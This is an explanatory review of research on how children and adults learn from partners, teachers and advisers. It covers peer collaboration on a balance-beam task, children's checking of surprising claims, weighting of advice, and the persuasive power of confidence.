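A child can say that an adult is right without believing it. In *The Quest for Truth* (2025), some children tested an experimenter's surprising claim and so knew that it was false, but 43% of them still endorsed it with one type of experimenter and 29% with another. A child loses little by going along with an adult when the only task is to point at a strip. In the sticker game, going along meant missing a sticker in every round, so the nine children who never found one were probably not just being polite. They may have believed the adult each time, or been unable to stop themselves from doing what she said.

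## What happens when a learner works with a partner who is wrong?

A partner who is wrong can persuade a child to abandon a better way of reasoning, and the effect can last for at least a month. University students who discuss their coursework, however, tend to settle on the right answer. In both cases, partners have to explain their answers, so a learner may keep using a partner's reasoning after they stop working together. The children in the line task, by contrast, agreed with three mistaken adults but ignored them when choosing a strip for the bridge.

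### Predicting a balance beam

Tudge (1992), in *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, tested 162 children aged five to nine at a school in Ithaca, New York. Each child saw a beam with weights on both sides of its centre and blocks holding it level, then predicted whether it would tip without the blocks and explained why. The children saw the beam move freely at the start, but after that the blocks stayed in, so they never found out whether their predictions were right.

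A balance beam stays level when the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre is the same on both sides. Three weights two steps out balance two weights three steps out, because both come to six. None of the children knew this. Tudge used their answers to 14 problems to work out which of several rules each child was following. He dropped nine children who had no idea of balance, which left 153.

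| Rule | What the child predicts | Children | Right answers out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The side with more weights tips. If the numbers are equal, the child guesses a side. | 11 | About 6 |
| 2 | The side with more weights tips. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances. | 52 | 6 |
| 3 | Like Rule 2, but the child sometimes considers distance when the numbers are equal. | 24 | 6 to 9 |
| 4 | The side with more weights tips. If the numbers are equal, the side with the weights farther out tips. | 35 | 10 |
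| 5 | Like Rule 4, but the child thinks distance may also matter when the numbers differ, and guesses. | 31 | About 10 |
| 6 | The child multiplies number by distance. | 0 | 14 |

The last column follows from the mix of problems. In six of the 14 problems, one side had more weights but the other side's weights were farther from the fulcrum. The side with more weights went down in two of these, the side with the farther weights went down in two, and the beam balanced in two.

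A few days later, 41 children worked through similar problems alone and the other 112 worked in pairs. In 19 pairs both children used the same rule, and in 37 their rules were one or two steps apart. Partners made separate predictions and explained them. If they disagreed, they had to talk until they settled on one answer, with the experimenter out of earshot. Nobody told them whether they were right. Each child took the test alone a few days later and again at least four weeks after that.

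The table shows the average rule in each group. Tudge analysed one randomly chosen child from each pair, because partners' results are not independent.

| Group | Before | During the session | A few days later | At least four weeks after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 3.00 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 3.00 |
| Partner used the same rule | 3.16 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.79 |
| Partner used a higher rule | 2.42 | 3.26 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
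| Partner used a lower rule | 4.29 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 3.65 |

Children with a more competent partner gained about two-thirds of a rule, and those with a less competent partner lost about as much. Neither of the other groups changed reliably. Tudge argues that children who had agreed just for the sake of agreeing would soon have gone back to their old rule. He also admits that the experimenter's silence may have strengthened the new beliefs, since children may expect an adult to correct a wrong answer.

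Slightly more pairs improved (23) than declined (21) in Tudge's study, although he describes decline as at least as common as improvement. Another 10 pairs stayed the same, and these counts leave out two pairs that compromised. Some declines barely change how many problems a child gets right. A child who slips from Rule 5 to Rule 4 stops considering something important but gets about as many right, whereas slipping from Rule 4 to Rule 2 means getting four more wrong.

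### Would the children have slipped anyway?

Some of these changes might have happened without a partner, through regression to the mean. On any test, some children score above their true ability by chance, and those children are more likely to end up as the stronger member of a pair. On average they will score lower on the next test, while children who scored below their ability will score higher.

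Tudge gives several reasons to think it can't explain everything. A Rule 2 child could be the stronger partner in one pair and the weaker in another, and children's outcomes depended on that position as well as on their starting rule. All five children who started at Rule 1, the lowest rule, and worked alone stayed there, while the two in the analysis who had a better partner moved up.

The evidence from the top of the scale is weaker. Four of the eight Rule 5 children who worked alone declined, compared with three of the eight who had a less competent partner. When Tudge left out everyone who had started at Rule 1 or Rule 5, the weaker partners' gains were still reliable at the final test. The stronger partners' losses were no longer reliable, although only nine of those children remained.

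The best evidence of harm comes from the Rule 4 children. None of the eight who worked alone declined, but seven of the 12 paired with a Rule 2 child did. Tudge assigned children with the same rule to groups largely at random. If partners had made no difference, all seven declines among these 20 children would have occurred in the pairs only about 1% of the time. The seven children had known that when both sides hold the same number of weights, the beam tips toward the side whose weights are farther out. They gave up that idea after talking to a partner who lacked it.

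### Hearing a reason and accepting it

Tudge also looked at what the partners said to each other. Coders who did not know how he had paired the children used recordings of the sessions to note whether each child heard reasoning from a higher or lower rule, and whether the child then used it to make and justify predictions. A child who gave in, perhaps to get on to the next problem, did not count as having accepted the partner's reasoning.

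| Change in rule by the final test | Accepted the partner's reasoning | Did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Less competent partners | +1.10 (10 children) | +0.22 (9 children) |
| More competent partners | −1.33 (9 children) | +0.12 (8 children) |

Almost all of the change, in both directions, was among children who had accepted their partner's reasoning. This counts against regression to the mean as an explanation, since it should have lowered the stronger partners' performance whether or not they were persuaded. However, the children who accepted worse reasoning may already have held their own rule less firmly. They had also, by definition, used the worse reasoning during the session. So the comparison is better evidence that the effects of persuasion last than that persuasion alone caused the change.

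Vygotsky's followers usually expect a learner's zone of proximal development to lie ahead of what the learner can do alone. Tudge suggests that a discussion can also create a zone behind that level, if the child accepts a partner's worse reasoning.

Whether a pair improved also depended on whether each child's rule was consistent, meaning that it gave a definite answer to every problem. Rules 2 and 4 are consistent, but a child using Rule 1, 3 or 5 has to guess on some problems. The table covers the pairs whose members used different rules.

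| More competent partner's rule | Less competent partner's rule | Improved | Declined | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Inconsistent | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistent | Consistent | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Inconsistent | Inconsistent | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Consistent | Consistent | 5 | 7 | 0 |

Only the pairs in the first row all improved. The stronger child in these pairs had an answer and a reason for every problem, while the weaker child was unsure about some of them and so had less to defend. The stronger child's guidance seems to have mattered, because weaker children did not find the better rule by themselves. Of the seven Rule 3 children who worked alone, five dropped to Rule 2, perhaps because they were more comfortable with a simple rule than with one that left them guessing. But there were only six pairs in the first row, and all six would have improved about 3% of the time even if the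 type of pair made no difference.

Tudge thinks the stronger partners in these pairs may have prevailed because they were more confident. He inferred confidence from the children's rules rather than measuring it, assuming that a child with a definite answer to everything will feel surer than one who has to guess. If confidence decided the outcome, most pairs in the second row should have declined, since the less competent child would have been the surer one, but they split almost evenly. Confidence may have helped the better reasoner prevail, but there is little sign here that it was enough for the worse reasoner to do so.

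### When an adult gives the wrong answer

Tudge's findings were surprising because earlier experiments, mostly inspired by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, had suggested that working together was almost entirely beneficial. Many tested conservation, the understanding that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes, as when someone pours water into a taller glass. Researchers paired a child who understood this with one who did not and asked them to agree on an answer. The child who did not understand usually came to understand it and still gave correct answers up to a month later, while the child who already understood rarely got worse.

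Tudge points out that in these pairs the child who was right was also more certain. Children who understand conservation see that the amount has to stay the same, so they have a reason to hold out against a partner who disagrees. The experiments therefore could not separate the effect of being right from the effect of being sure.

Children who understood conservation did not get worse, with one exception. In experiments from the 1970s that Tudge cites, Rosenthal and Zimmerman found that such children could start giving wrong answers after watching an adult do so. But the effect was short-lived. Robert and Charbonneau studied it in 1977 and 1978, and the title of their second paper refers to "its artificiality".

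Tudge's explanation is that the children who copied the adult were only agreeing, whereas the children in his study had changed their minds. Another possibility is that conservation is easier to recover than Rule 4. A child who has been misled about the water can reason that nobody added any or took any away. A child who has been talked out of Rule 4 has no such argument, and with the blocks in place cannot see what the beam would do. The experiments differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations, since one set used an adult whom children watched and the other used a classmate they argued with.

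A learner can sometimes improve by working with a partner who is wrong, even when the learner is wrong too. In some of the studies Tudge reviews, two children who both failed to understand conservation made progress together, although in others they did not. Smith and Murray found that the children who improved were those who were certain of their wrong answer, not those who had no firm view. A firm but mistaken belief may give a pair something definite to argue about.

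### Letting the beam move

In Tudge's first study, the children had only each other's opinions to rely on. Tudge, Winterhoff and Hogan (1996), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Collaborative Problem Solving with and without Feedback*, repeated the task with 180 children aged six to nine, but gave two-thirds of them feedback from the materials. As before, children worked alone or with a less, equally or more competent partner, and then took two individual tests.

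Children who got feedback improved significantly more than those who did not, and having a partner helped only when there was no feedback. This would make sense if children get some of the same information from the beam as from a good partner, since a child who can see which way the beam tips has less need of someone else's opinion. Tudge also mentions that in an earlier study of his, children who received feedback showed no sign of declining.

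With or without feedback, children were far more likely to benefit from working together if their partner reasoned at a higher level and the two reached a shared understanding. A child who sees the beam tip learns that a prediction was wrong but still has to work out why.

The two studies differ on whether the average child gains from having a partner when there is no feedback. In the first, the weaker partners' gains and the stronger partners' losses roughly cancelled out, while in the second, having a partner helped. So the first study is better evidence that a mistaken partner can do harm than of how often this happens.

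Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) found that feedback can also hurt. It helped children solve mathematics problems if nobody had taught them a correct strategy, but had negative effects on those who had just learned one. In their second experiment, all 101 children knew a correct strategy, and those who got no feedback did better than those who were told the correct answers. Feedback may therefore protect a child from a mistaken partner but be of little use to a child who already knows what to do.

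### Students who talk it over

University teachers often use peer instruction, in which students answer a question, discuss it with a neighbour and answer it again. Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, collected 1,657 responses from 208 students to 86 multiple-choice questions in six psychology and educational psychology classes. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after each discussion. They did not learn the right answer until everyone had answered twice. They therefore had to settle disagreements by talking, like the children in Tudge's first study.

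Accuracy rose from 65% before discussion to 72% after. When partners disagreed, students who were right switched to a wrong answer 21% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right one 42% of the time. No comparison group answered twice without talking. But students whose partner agreed with them changed their answer less than 3% of the time, so second thoughts alone probably explain little of the improvement.

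Deference to the more confident partner doesn't fully explain why students' accuracy rose. It would have raised accuracy somewhat, because the more confident students were more often right. But Tullis and Goldstone calculated that always choosing the more confident partner's answer would have produced an accuracy of 69%, and the students did better than that. After a disagreement, they ended up with the more confident partner's answer only 58% of the time. Among equally confident students with equally confident partners, the odds of keeping an answer were about 4.5 times as high if it was right.

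Tullis and Goldstone conclude that explaining an answer aloud tests whether it is coherent, which gives correct answers an advantage. This is plausible, but a rating from 1 to 10 is a crude measure of confidence, so some of the apparent advantage of being right could reflect differences in confidence that the ratings didn't capture. Most of the students did not have to tell their partner how confident they were, but the partner could still have heard it in their voice.

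The students also missed many chances to learn from each other. If every pair in which one partner had the right answer had settled on it, accuracy would have reached 80%, so discussion achieved a little under half of the possible gain. When both partners gave the same wrong answer, they became about one point more confident in it. Their confidence rose slightly more when they agreed on a right answer, but a student can't tell from feeling surer after a discussion whether the shared answer is right.

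### When the better answer wins

Tudge's results give little reason to think that age explains the difference between the students and the children. Five-year-olds gained as much from a better partner as eight- and nine-year-olds did, and children of all ages were about equally likely to decline with a worse one. The kind of question seems to matter more.

Tullis and Goldstone expect discussion to work best when a person who knows the answer can show why it is right, as in mathematics and logic. They cite an experiment by Trouche, Sander and Mercier in which good arguments changed people's minds about a reasoning problem more than confidence did. On simple questions of fact or perception, there may be no argument to give. Koriat found that when most people get such a question wrong, discussing it leads more people to choose the wrong answer and makes them more confident in it.

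The children could not test their answers because blocks held the balance beam in place. A Rule 4 child could say that the weights were farther out on one side, and a Rule 2 child could reply that there were three on each, but neither could prove the other wrong. Removing the blocks would have settled the disagreement. Without such a test, the better reasoner has to explain the reason, and the partner has to understand it well enough to use it. Someone who relies on AI systems to argue both sides of a question faces the same difficulty.

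Even a discussion that goes well may do little for the partner who already knew more. Young, a psychologist at Occidental College, had 44 undergraduates answer questions about evolution alone, then with a partner, and alone again several weeks later. Most people wrongly think a whole species gradually changes, rather than some of its members surviving and reproducing more than others. Working together did not help the higher-scoring student in each pair.

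## When do learners check a claim for themselves?

Most preschoolers who hear a surprising claim do not check it, even when they could do so in a few seconds. From about the age of six, children check more often and choose better tests. Children also check more when they have just come across obvious errors. In Tudge's first study, the blocks under the balance beam stopped children from testing their answers. Other researchers have instead left children alone with everything they need to test an adult's claim.

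### Measuring a search for evidence

Researchers can rarely tell from a learner's answer whether the learner checked a claim, so they watch what the learner does before giving a final answer. They record whether the learner looks for evidence, how much, and whether that evidence could have shown the claim to be false. Suppose an adult says that the smallest of five dolls is the heaviest. A child who lifts the smallest and the biggest could find out that the adult is wrong, especially by holding one in each hand, but a child who picks up only the biggest has nothing to compare it with.

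Even then, the child may have picked up the dolls just to play with them. Some experiments therefore include a second group of children, who hear the adult confirm what they already think. If both groups handle the dolls equally often, the surprising claim probably did not prompt the search.

### Is the smallest doll the heaviest?

NPR Illinois' *Kids Start To Test Surprising Claims By Early Elementary School* (2017) describes how Ronfard, Chen and Harris used this task with nearly 200 children aged three to eight in China. Almost all the children first said that the biggest doll was the heaviest, which was true. When the adult said the smallest doll was the heaviest, only 13% of preschoolers and 8% of school-age children kept their answer. After the adult left the room, the school-age children who had heard the false claim tended to pick up the smallest and biggest dolls, while the preschoolers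 handled the dolls less purposefully. Children who had compared the two dolls were more likely to reject the claim afterwards than to accept it.

Ronfard, Ünlütabak and colleagues repeated the task with 153 younger children in *Preschoolers in Belarus and Turkey accept an adult’s counter-intuitive claim*. *The Quest for Truth* used the task with 144 children aged five to seven in the Toronto area. Some met an adult with a local accent and others met an adult with a foreign one. The table covers the children who heard the false claim.

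| Children | Accepted the claim at first | Picked up the dolls needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, aged 3–5 | 87% | 10 of 41 (24%) |
| Turkey, aged 3–6 | 90% | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| Toronto, aged 5–7, foreign accent | 86% | 35 of 73 (48%) |
| Toronto, aged 5–7, local accent | 87% | 51 of 71 (72%) |

The four groups accepted the claim about equally often but differed greatly in how often they tested it. Age may not explain the whole difference, because the children lived in different countries and the Toronto study used a looser standard for testing the claim. It counted any child who lifted the smallest doll and one other, while the other two counts required lifting both the smallest and the biggest.

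The preschoolers in Belarus and Turkey explored the dolls no more after the false claim than after a true one, so even the 21 who lifted both dolls may not have been testing the claim. Only 10 of those 21 later said that the biggest doll was the heaviest.

Many of the others seem to have sincerely believed the adult. In Turkey, the experimenter put a box of candy on one side of a balance scale and promised the candy to any child who could lift it by putting a heavy enough doll on the other side. Only the biggest doll would work. On their first try, 33% of the children who had heard the false claim chose that doll, compared with 95% of those who had heard the truth. Most of the rest chose the smallest. In Corriveau and Harris's bridge task, by contrast, children who had agreed with mistaken adults ignored them as soon as a prize was at stake. Those children could see which strip was longest,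 but the children in Turkey couldn't see how much the dolls weighed.

When their first doll failed to lift the candy, 16 of the 25 children who tried again switched to the biggest. So most of them could learn from evidence when they saw it, but few had looked for it. Ronfard and colleagues suggest that preschoolers may see less reason to doubt an adult, or may not work out how to test what the adult says. Shyness about touching the dolls is an unlikely reason, since pushing the tray closer to some of the children in Belarus made no difference. Preschoolers do seem to value other people's checks. In *Children's evaluation of verified and unverified claims* (2018), which tested 120 children aged three to seven, even preschoolers thought a claim more acceptable if someone had verified it properly.

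The Toronto results suggest that checking a claim is not simply a sign of distrust. Children checked the claims of foreign-accented adults less than those of local-accented adults, even though children in other research have preferred to learn from people with a local accent. At the end, 59% of those who had met a foreign-accented adult still accepted the false claim, compared with 38% of those who had met a local-accented adult. *The Quest for Truth* offers several possible reasons. The children may have taken the local speaker more seriously and so found her claim more surprising. They may have thought that dolls from a distant place could work differently. Or they may have felt less free to touch things around a person with an unfamiliar accent.

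### Doubt or curiosity?

Younger children will test some surprising claims. In an experiment with 109 children aged four to six, an adult said that a rock was soft and then left the room. Most children at each age tested the claim, according to *Studies Show Children Don’t Believe Everything They Are Told* (2022), a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development. Feeling one rock is simpler than comparing the weights of several dolls, which may be why the younger children managed it. They may also have believed the adult and wanted to feel a soft rock.

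To learn more about children's reasons, the same researchers asked 154 children aged four to seven what another child should do after hearing such claims. Six- and seven-year-olds were more likely than younger children to fit the test to the claim. They suggested touching the rock if the adult had said it was soft, and touching both the rock and the sponge if the adult had said the sponge was harder. Older children also more often explained that the point was to find out whether the adult was right.

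Cottrell, Torres and colleagues (2022), in *Older children verify adult claims because they are skeptical of those claims*, report that the odds of a child expressing doubt were 2.7 times as high with each additional year of age, and the odds of suggesting a suitable test were 1.42 times as high. If 30% of five-year-olds did each of these things, about 54% of six-year-olds would express doubt and 38% would suggest a suitable test. Among children of the same age, those who suggested better tests were also more likely to express doubt. This correlation does not establish the "because" in the title, since a child who thinks more carefully might do both without one causing the other.

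Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard (2024), in *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, examined how doubt leads children to test a claim. They showed 174 children in Norway, aged four to seven, pictures of objects along with an adult's surprising claims, such as that a small rock was much heavier than two bigger ones. An experimenter then asked whether each claim was true, whether the child was sure, and whether and how the child would find out.

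The children rejected about 70% of the claims, far more than in the doll experiments. One likely reason is that the person asking had not made the claim and had offered "not true" as a possible answer.

Older children rejected more of the claims. They were also more confident in their answers, although Hermansen and colleagues had expected them to be less confident. Seven-year-olds were most confident when they rejected a claim, while four-year-olds were most confident when they believed one. Four-year-olds who doubt an adult may therefore be less ready than seven-year-olds to act on that doubt.

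About three-quarters of the children wanted to find out whether at least some of the claims were true, but 43% of these never suggested a relevant test. Older children suggested better tests. Asking half of the children to explain why they were sure or unsure did not improve their tests. However, those who could give a plausible reason, such as that bigger things are usually heavier, did suggest better tests, perhaps because knowing what made a claim unlikely helped them see what to compare.

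Recognising a good test may be easier than inventing one, but the evidence for this is thin. When the experimenter offered three possible tests for each of three new claims, 82% of the children picked the most efficient test at least once, compared with the 70% expected from guessing.

### Checking more after obvious errors

In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested whether errors about one subject make children check claims about another. In their first experiment, 60 children aged four to six judged 12 statements about animals in an electronic book. For half of the children, all the statements were true, and for the other half, four were plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The pictures beside the statements were always accurate, and most children could tell which statements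 were wrong.

The next chapter was about invented aliens called zorpies. The children heard that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and saw 20 zorpies wearing dark glasses. They could tap a zorpie to remove its glasses, then accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie.

Children who had seen only true statements checked an average of 2.17 zorpies, while those who had seen some false statements checked 6.63. Some children in the second group checked all or nearly all of the zorpies, but the difference remained when the researchers capped the count at eight checks per child.

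A single zorpie without three eyes would disprove the claim, but proving it would require checking all 20. Every zorpie had three eyes, so the experiment could not show whether children would catch a false claim. Orticio and colleagues therefore simulated what would have happened if some zorpies had been exceptions. The chance of finding an exception can also be calculated directly. If two of the 20 were exceptions, a child who checked two zorpies would have a 19% chance of finding at least one, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance.

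In a second experiment, 62 children aged four to seven saw statements about animals as separate search results, each read in a different voice. The share of false statements ranged from none to 80%. The more false statements the children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and older children adjusted more than younger ones. No single speaker made all the errors, so the children must have been judging something broader, perhaps the search engine or the computer. Each level had only 12 or 13 children, and the overall trend would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

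Orticio and colleagues emphasise that the errors made children check new claims instead of dismissing them. In the first experiment, 57 of the 60 children correctly accepted the claim about zorpies. But in the second, three of the 12 children who had heard the most false statements rejected the claim, although every zorpie they checked had three eyes. Too many errors may lead some children to reject true claims or doubt the evidence.

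Orticio and colleagues also warn that protecting children from all false information could make them less inclined to check. Their experiments support this over a few minutes, but they did not test whether the effect lasts. The errors they used were also blatant, and they acknowledge that errors children can't detect would probably not make them more sceptical. Children may therefore check a source with hard-to-notice errors no more than they check an accurate one.

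The game also made checking unusually easy. Every child had to check one zorpie and could press a button to check more. Without such help, preschoolers may not look further even when they have good reason to. Orticio and colleagues cite an experiment by Hermansen and others in which preschoolers saw evidence that conflicted with what they had been told. The children rarely sought more evidence and found it hard to disregard the misleading statement.

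### What a lesson leaves out

Teaching can reduce exploration even when everything the teacher says is true. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave preschoolers a toy with four non-obvious functions, including a squeaker and a light. In one group, an adult who seemed familiar with the toy deliberately showed the children how to make it squeak. Other children saw an adult discover the squeak by accident, a lesson that broke off just after the squeak, or no demonstration. Children who saw the complete lesson tried fewer things with the toy and found fewer of its other functions.

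The learners' behaviour makes sense if they assumed that a knowledgeable teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. They had no reason to assume this when the lesson was interrupted, because the teacher might have had more to show.

Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of Omission*, found that children explore a toy more if its teacher has left things out before. Six-year-olds watched a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy. For some children, the toy had only that function, while others knew it had three more. The teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy, which children explored more broadly if the first lesson had been incomplete. The teacher had said nothing false, so children could not have detected the omission just by counting the teacher's right and wrong answers.

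In both experiments, the children were looking for missing information, not testing whether the teacher was right. But as with the zorpies, how much they searched depended on how far they thought they could rely on what they had been given.

### When is a check worth the cost?

Checking takes time and effort, so checking every claim would be wasteful. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, a learner loses 20 points by acting on a wrong claim, and checking uses up 1 point. If a check always reveals an error in time to avoid the loss, it saves an average of 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. Checking is worthwhile here because it saves more points than it uses.

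Now suppose the learner trusts the informant and thinks the chance of error is only 2%. The expected saving seems to be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, so checking no longer looks worthwhile. With these point values, the learner should check only if the chance of error is above 1/20, or 5%.

If the chance is really 10%, a learner who checks none of 100 claims would lose an average of 200 points, compared with 100 points for checking them all. A learner who never checks may not notice the errors, and so may go on believing that the chance is 2%.

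Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how well the check detects errors. If it catches only half of them, it saves an average of 1 point when the chance of error is 10%, which just makes up for the point lost by checking. Even a check that takes little effort may be useless to a child who does not know which dolls to compare.

An occasional check can be worthwhile even when the claim itself doesn't seem to justify the effort, because it also helps the learner judge the informant. A learner who checked ten randomly chosen claims would have a 65% chance of finding at least one error if the informant were wrong 10% of the time, but only an 18% chance if the informant were wrong 2% of the time. Finding an error would be a good reason to check more often.

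## How do adults weigh an adviser's confidence and expertise?

Adults usually move their estimates less than halfway towards an adviser's. When they can't see how accurate an adviser is, they move further if the adviser sounds confident. Overconfidence damages an adviser's credibility once people see the mistakes, but people are less inclined to look for mistakes when the adviser sounds sure.

### How far people move

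In a judge–adviser task with numerical answers, researchers measure an adviser's influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, hears an adviser say 140 and settles on 112. The estimate has moved 12 coins across a gap of 40, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it fully. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, so a high weight could be good judgement or over-reliance.

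In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) gave 30 students 15 questions about the dates of historical events. The students answered alone, then saw each question again with another student's estimate and gave a final answer. Although they earned a bonus for each final answer more accurate than average, they gave the advice a mean weight of only 0.27. The mean weight was below 0.5 for 28 of the 30 students.

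In Yaniv's sample question about when the Suez Canal opened, the first estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two estimates would give an answer less than two years off, while putting a weight of 0.27 on the adviser's estimate would give 1885. Averaging works so well here because one person guessed too late and the other too early.

Pooling 129 datasets from such experiments gives a somewhat higher mean weight of 0.39. Expertise affects this weight, though perhaps less than it should. The mean is 0.48 when people have reason to think the advice is good, 0.37 when they know nothing about its quality and 0.32 when they have reason to think it is poor.

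Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this underuse of advice egocentric discounting. People in their experiments could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Yaniv attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. In line with this, the students who knew more gave advice less weight. They also gave less weight to advice further from their own answer.

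How much accuracy people lose by discounting advice depends on how good the adviser is. The table shows the typical error that remains after taking advice, as a share of the person's original error. The figures apply when neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated.

| Weight of advice | Adviser as accurate as the judge | Adviser with half the judge's typical error |
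|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

Giving advice a weight of 0.3 achieves most of the possible improvement when the adviser is equally accurate, but only about half when the adviser is much better. Discounting advice is therefore a small mistake with peers and a large one with experts, provided people can tell who the experts are.

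Giving a competent adviser less than half the weight may not be a mistake outside the laboratory. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* says that an ideal judge would give at least half the weight to an adviser who is at least as good as the judge. But *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, argues that people bring habits to the experiment from a world in which trusting too much can have very bad results. An adviser in a laboratory has no reason to mislead anyone, whereas a salesperson might.

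A mean weight also doesn't show how individuals respond to advice. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it and the rest ignoring it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies to separate these possibilities. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Unlike the three-year-olds in the sticker game, adults seldom adopted the advice completely, although adults in these tasks usually start with their own estimate and don't know how good the adviser is.

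### Why follow the more confident adviser?

The confidence heuristic is the rule of believing people in proportion to how sure they sound. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a paper by Thomas and McFadyen (1995), which shows mathematically when the rule works well.

Two friends are choosing between two restaurants. Both want the better one, and both would rather eat together than apart. One has heard detailed reports from her sister, and the other knows nothing about either restaurant. If each friend sounds only as confident as the evidence warrants, and the less confident one gives way, they will go where the better-informed friend would have chosen. They don't have to discuss the evidence, which is useful when it is hard to put into words.

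The argument depends on the friends wanting the same thing. A used-car dealer may know more than the customer about how long a car will last. But the dealer also gains by sounding sure that it will last for years, so the customer can't infer much from the dealer's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the partner could not see. One partner's picture closely resembled the suspect, while the other's resembled nobody in particular. The students could talk before choosing, and their pay depended on both partners' choices.

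The students with strong evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, the effects were similar whether partners talked face to face or typed messages, which suggests that people convey confidence mainly through words. Partners with strong evidence also typically suggested an answer first, and speaking first may itself be persuasive.

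Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found that more confident advisers were more persuasive. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the advisers in that research chose how confident to be, and that the more confident ones tended to be more accurate. The advisers also earned rewards when the person they advised was right. The people they advised therefore had good reason to give weight to their confidence.

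To test whether people follow unjustified confidence, researchers have to separate confidence from accuracy. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two-thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, according to a news release from Wake Forest University.

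The students also mistakenly thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and had been right more often. Suppose that one adviser gives each of ten stocks a 70% chance of rising, another gives each a 95% chance, and seven rise. Both advisers expected each stock to rise, so both were right about the same seven. But the first described the risk accurately, while the second would have left a client badly prepared for the three losses. Someone who remembers only the bold predictions that came true may credit the second adviser with more knowledge.

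*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports, however, that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This preference disappears when the situation itself seems highly certain. Reflective people may reason that an expert on the stock market would know how unpredictable it is. Similarly, the older children in the Yellowstone experiment preferred the expert who admitted that nobody could count the leaves.

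How much the heuristic misleads people in everyday life depends on how well confidence tracks accuracy, and the evidence is mixed. Sah and colleagues cite some studies that find a relationship, often a weak one, and others that find none. *Trust is a two way street* describes the relationship as weak to nonexistent and adds that people rely on confidence even when advisers inflate it to gain influence.

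### When people see the mistakes

Tenney's witness studies found that speakers lose more credibility after a confident error than after a hesitant one. Sah and colleagues tested whether a confident error also reduces a speaker's influence. In their first experiment, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. An adviser, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures, then suggested a ten-pound range for each stranger, and participants could revise their estimates.

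Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and either about 95% or about 30% confident. Participants learned the true weight after each answer. For the last five photographs, the adviser was always right but gave no confidence level, and participants got no feedback. They then rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

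| Adviser's record on the first five photographs | Rating if confident | Rating if hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Participants rated a confident adviser higher than a hesitant one when both had been accurate, but lower when both had made the same mistakes. Confidence made no reliable difference to how far participants moved their answers toward the advice. They moved 84% of the distance if the adviser had been accurate and 54% if not, and confidence didn't clearly lower the second figure.

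One possible reason is a flaw in the measure. Sah and colleagues ignored the direction in which people moved, so they would count someone who moved away from a discredited adviser's advice as persuaded. If overconfidence drove some people away, the measure could miss it. This flaw also makes it hard to interpret the 54% as continued trust.

Their second experiment, with 377 people and five photographs, varied whether participants could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some received feedback after every answer, some received none, and some could buy feedback with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy. The table combines the results for accurate and inaccurate advisers.

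| Feedback on the adviser | Movement after confident advice | Movement after hesitant advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences are reliable. Without feedback, people followed a confident adviser about as readily when the adviser was always wrong as when the adviser was always right.

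When participants could buy feedback, only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. Feedback cost one ticket, and a participant could earn at most two per photograph, so buying it made little sense to anyone who expected a confident adviser to be right. But this also means that people are least likely to discover an adviser's errors when the adviser is overconfident.

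People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way toward confident advice and 42% of the way toward hesitant advice, whereas those who bought some moved about two-thirds of the way toward both. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, it may not have caused the whole difference; the buyers may have been warier of confidence from the start.

People also have to remember how sure the adviser was, and when Tenney distracted adults, they went back to favouring the most confident witness. Sah and colleagues made this easy to remember by showing participants five consistent results in a few minutes.

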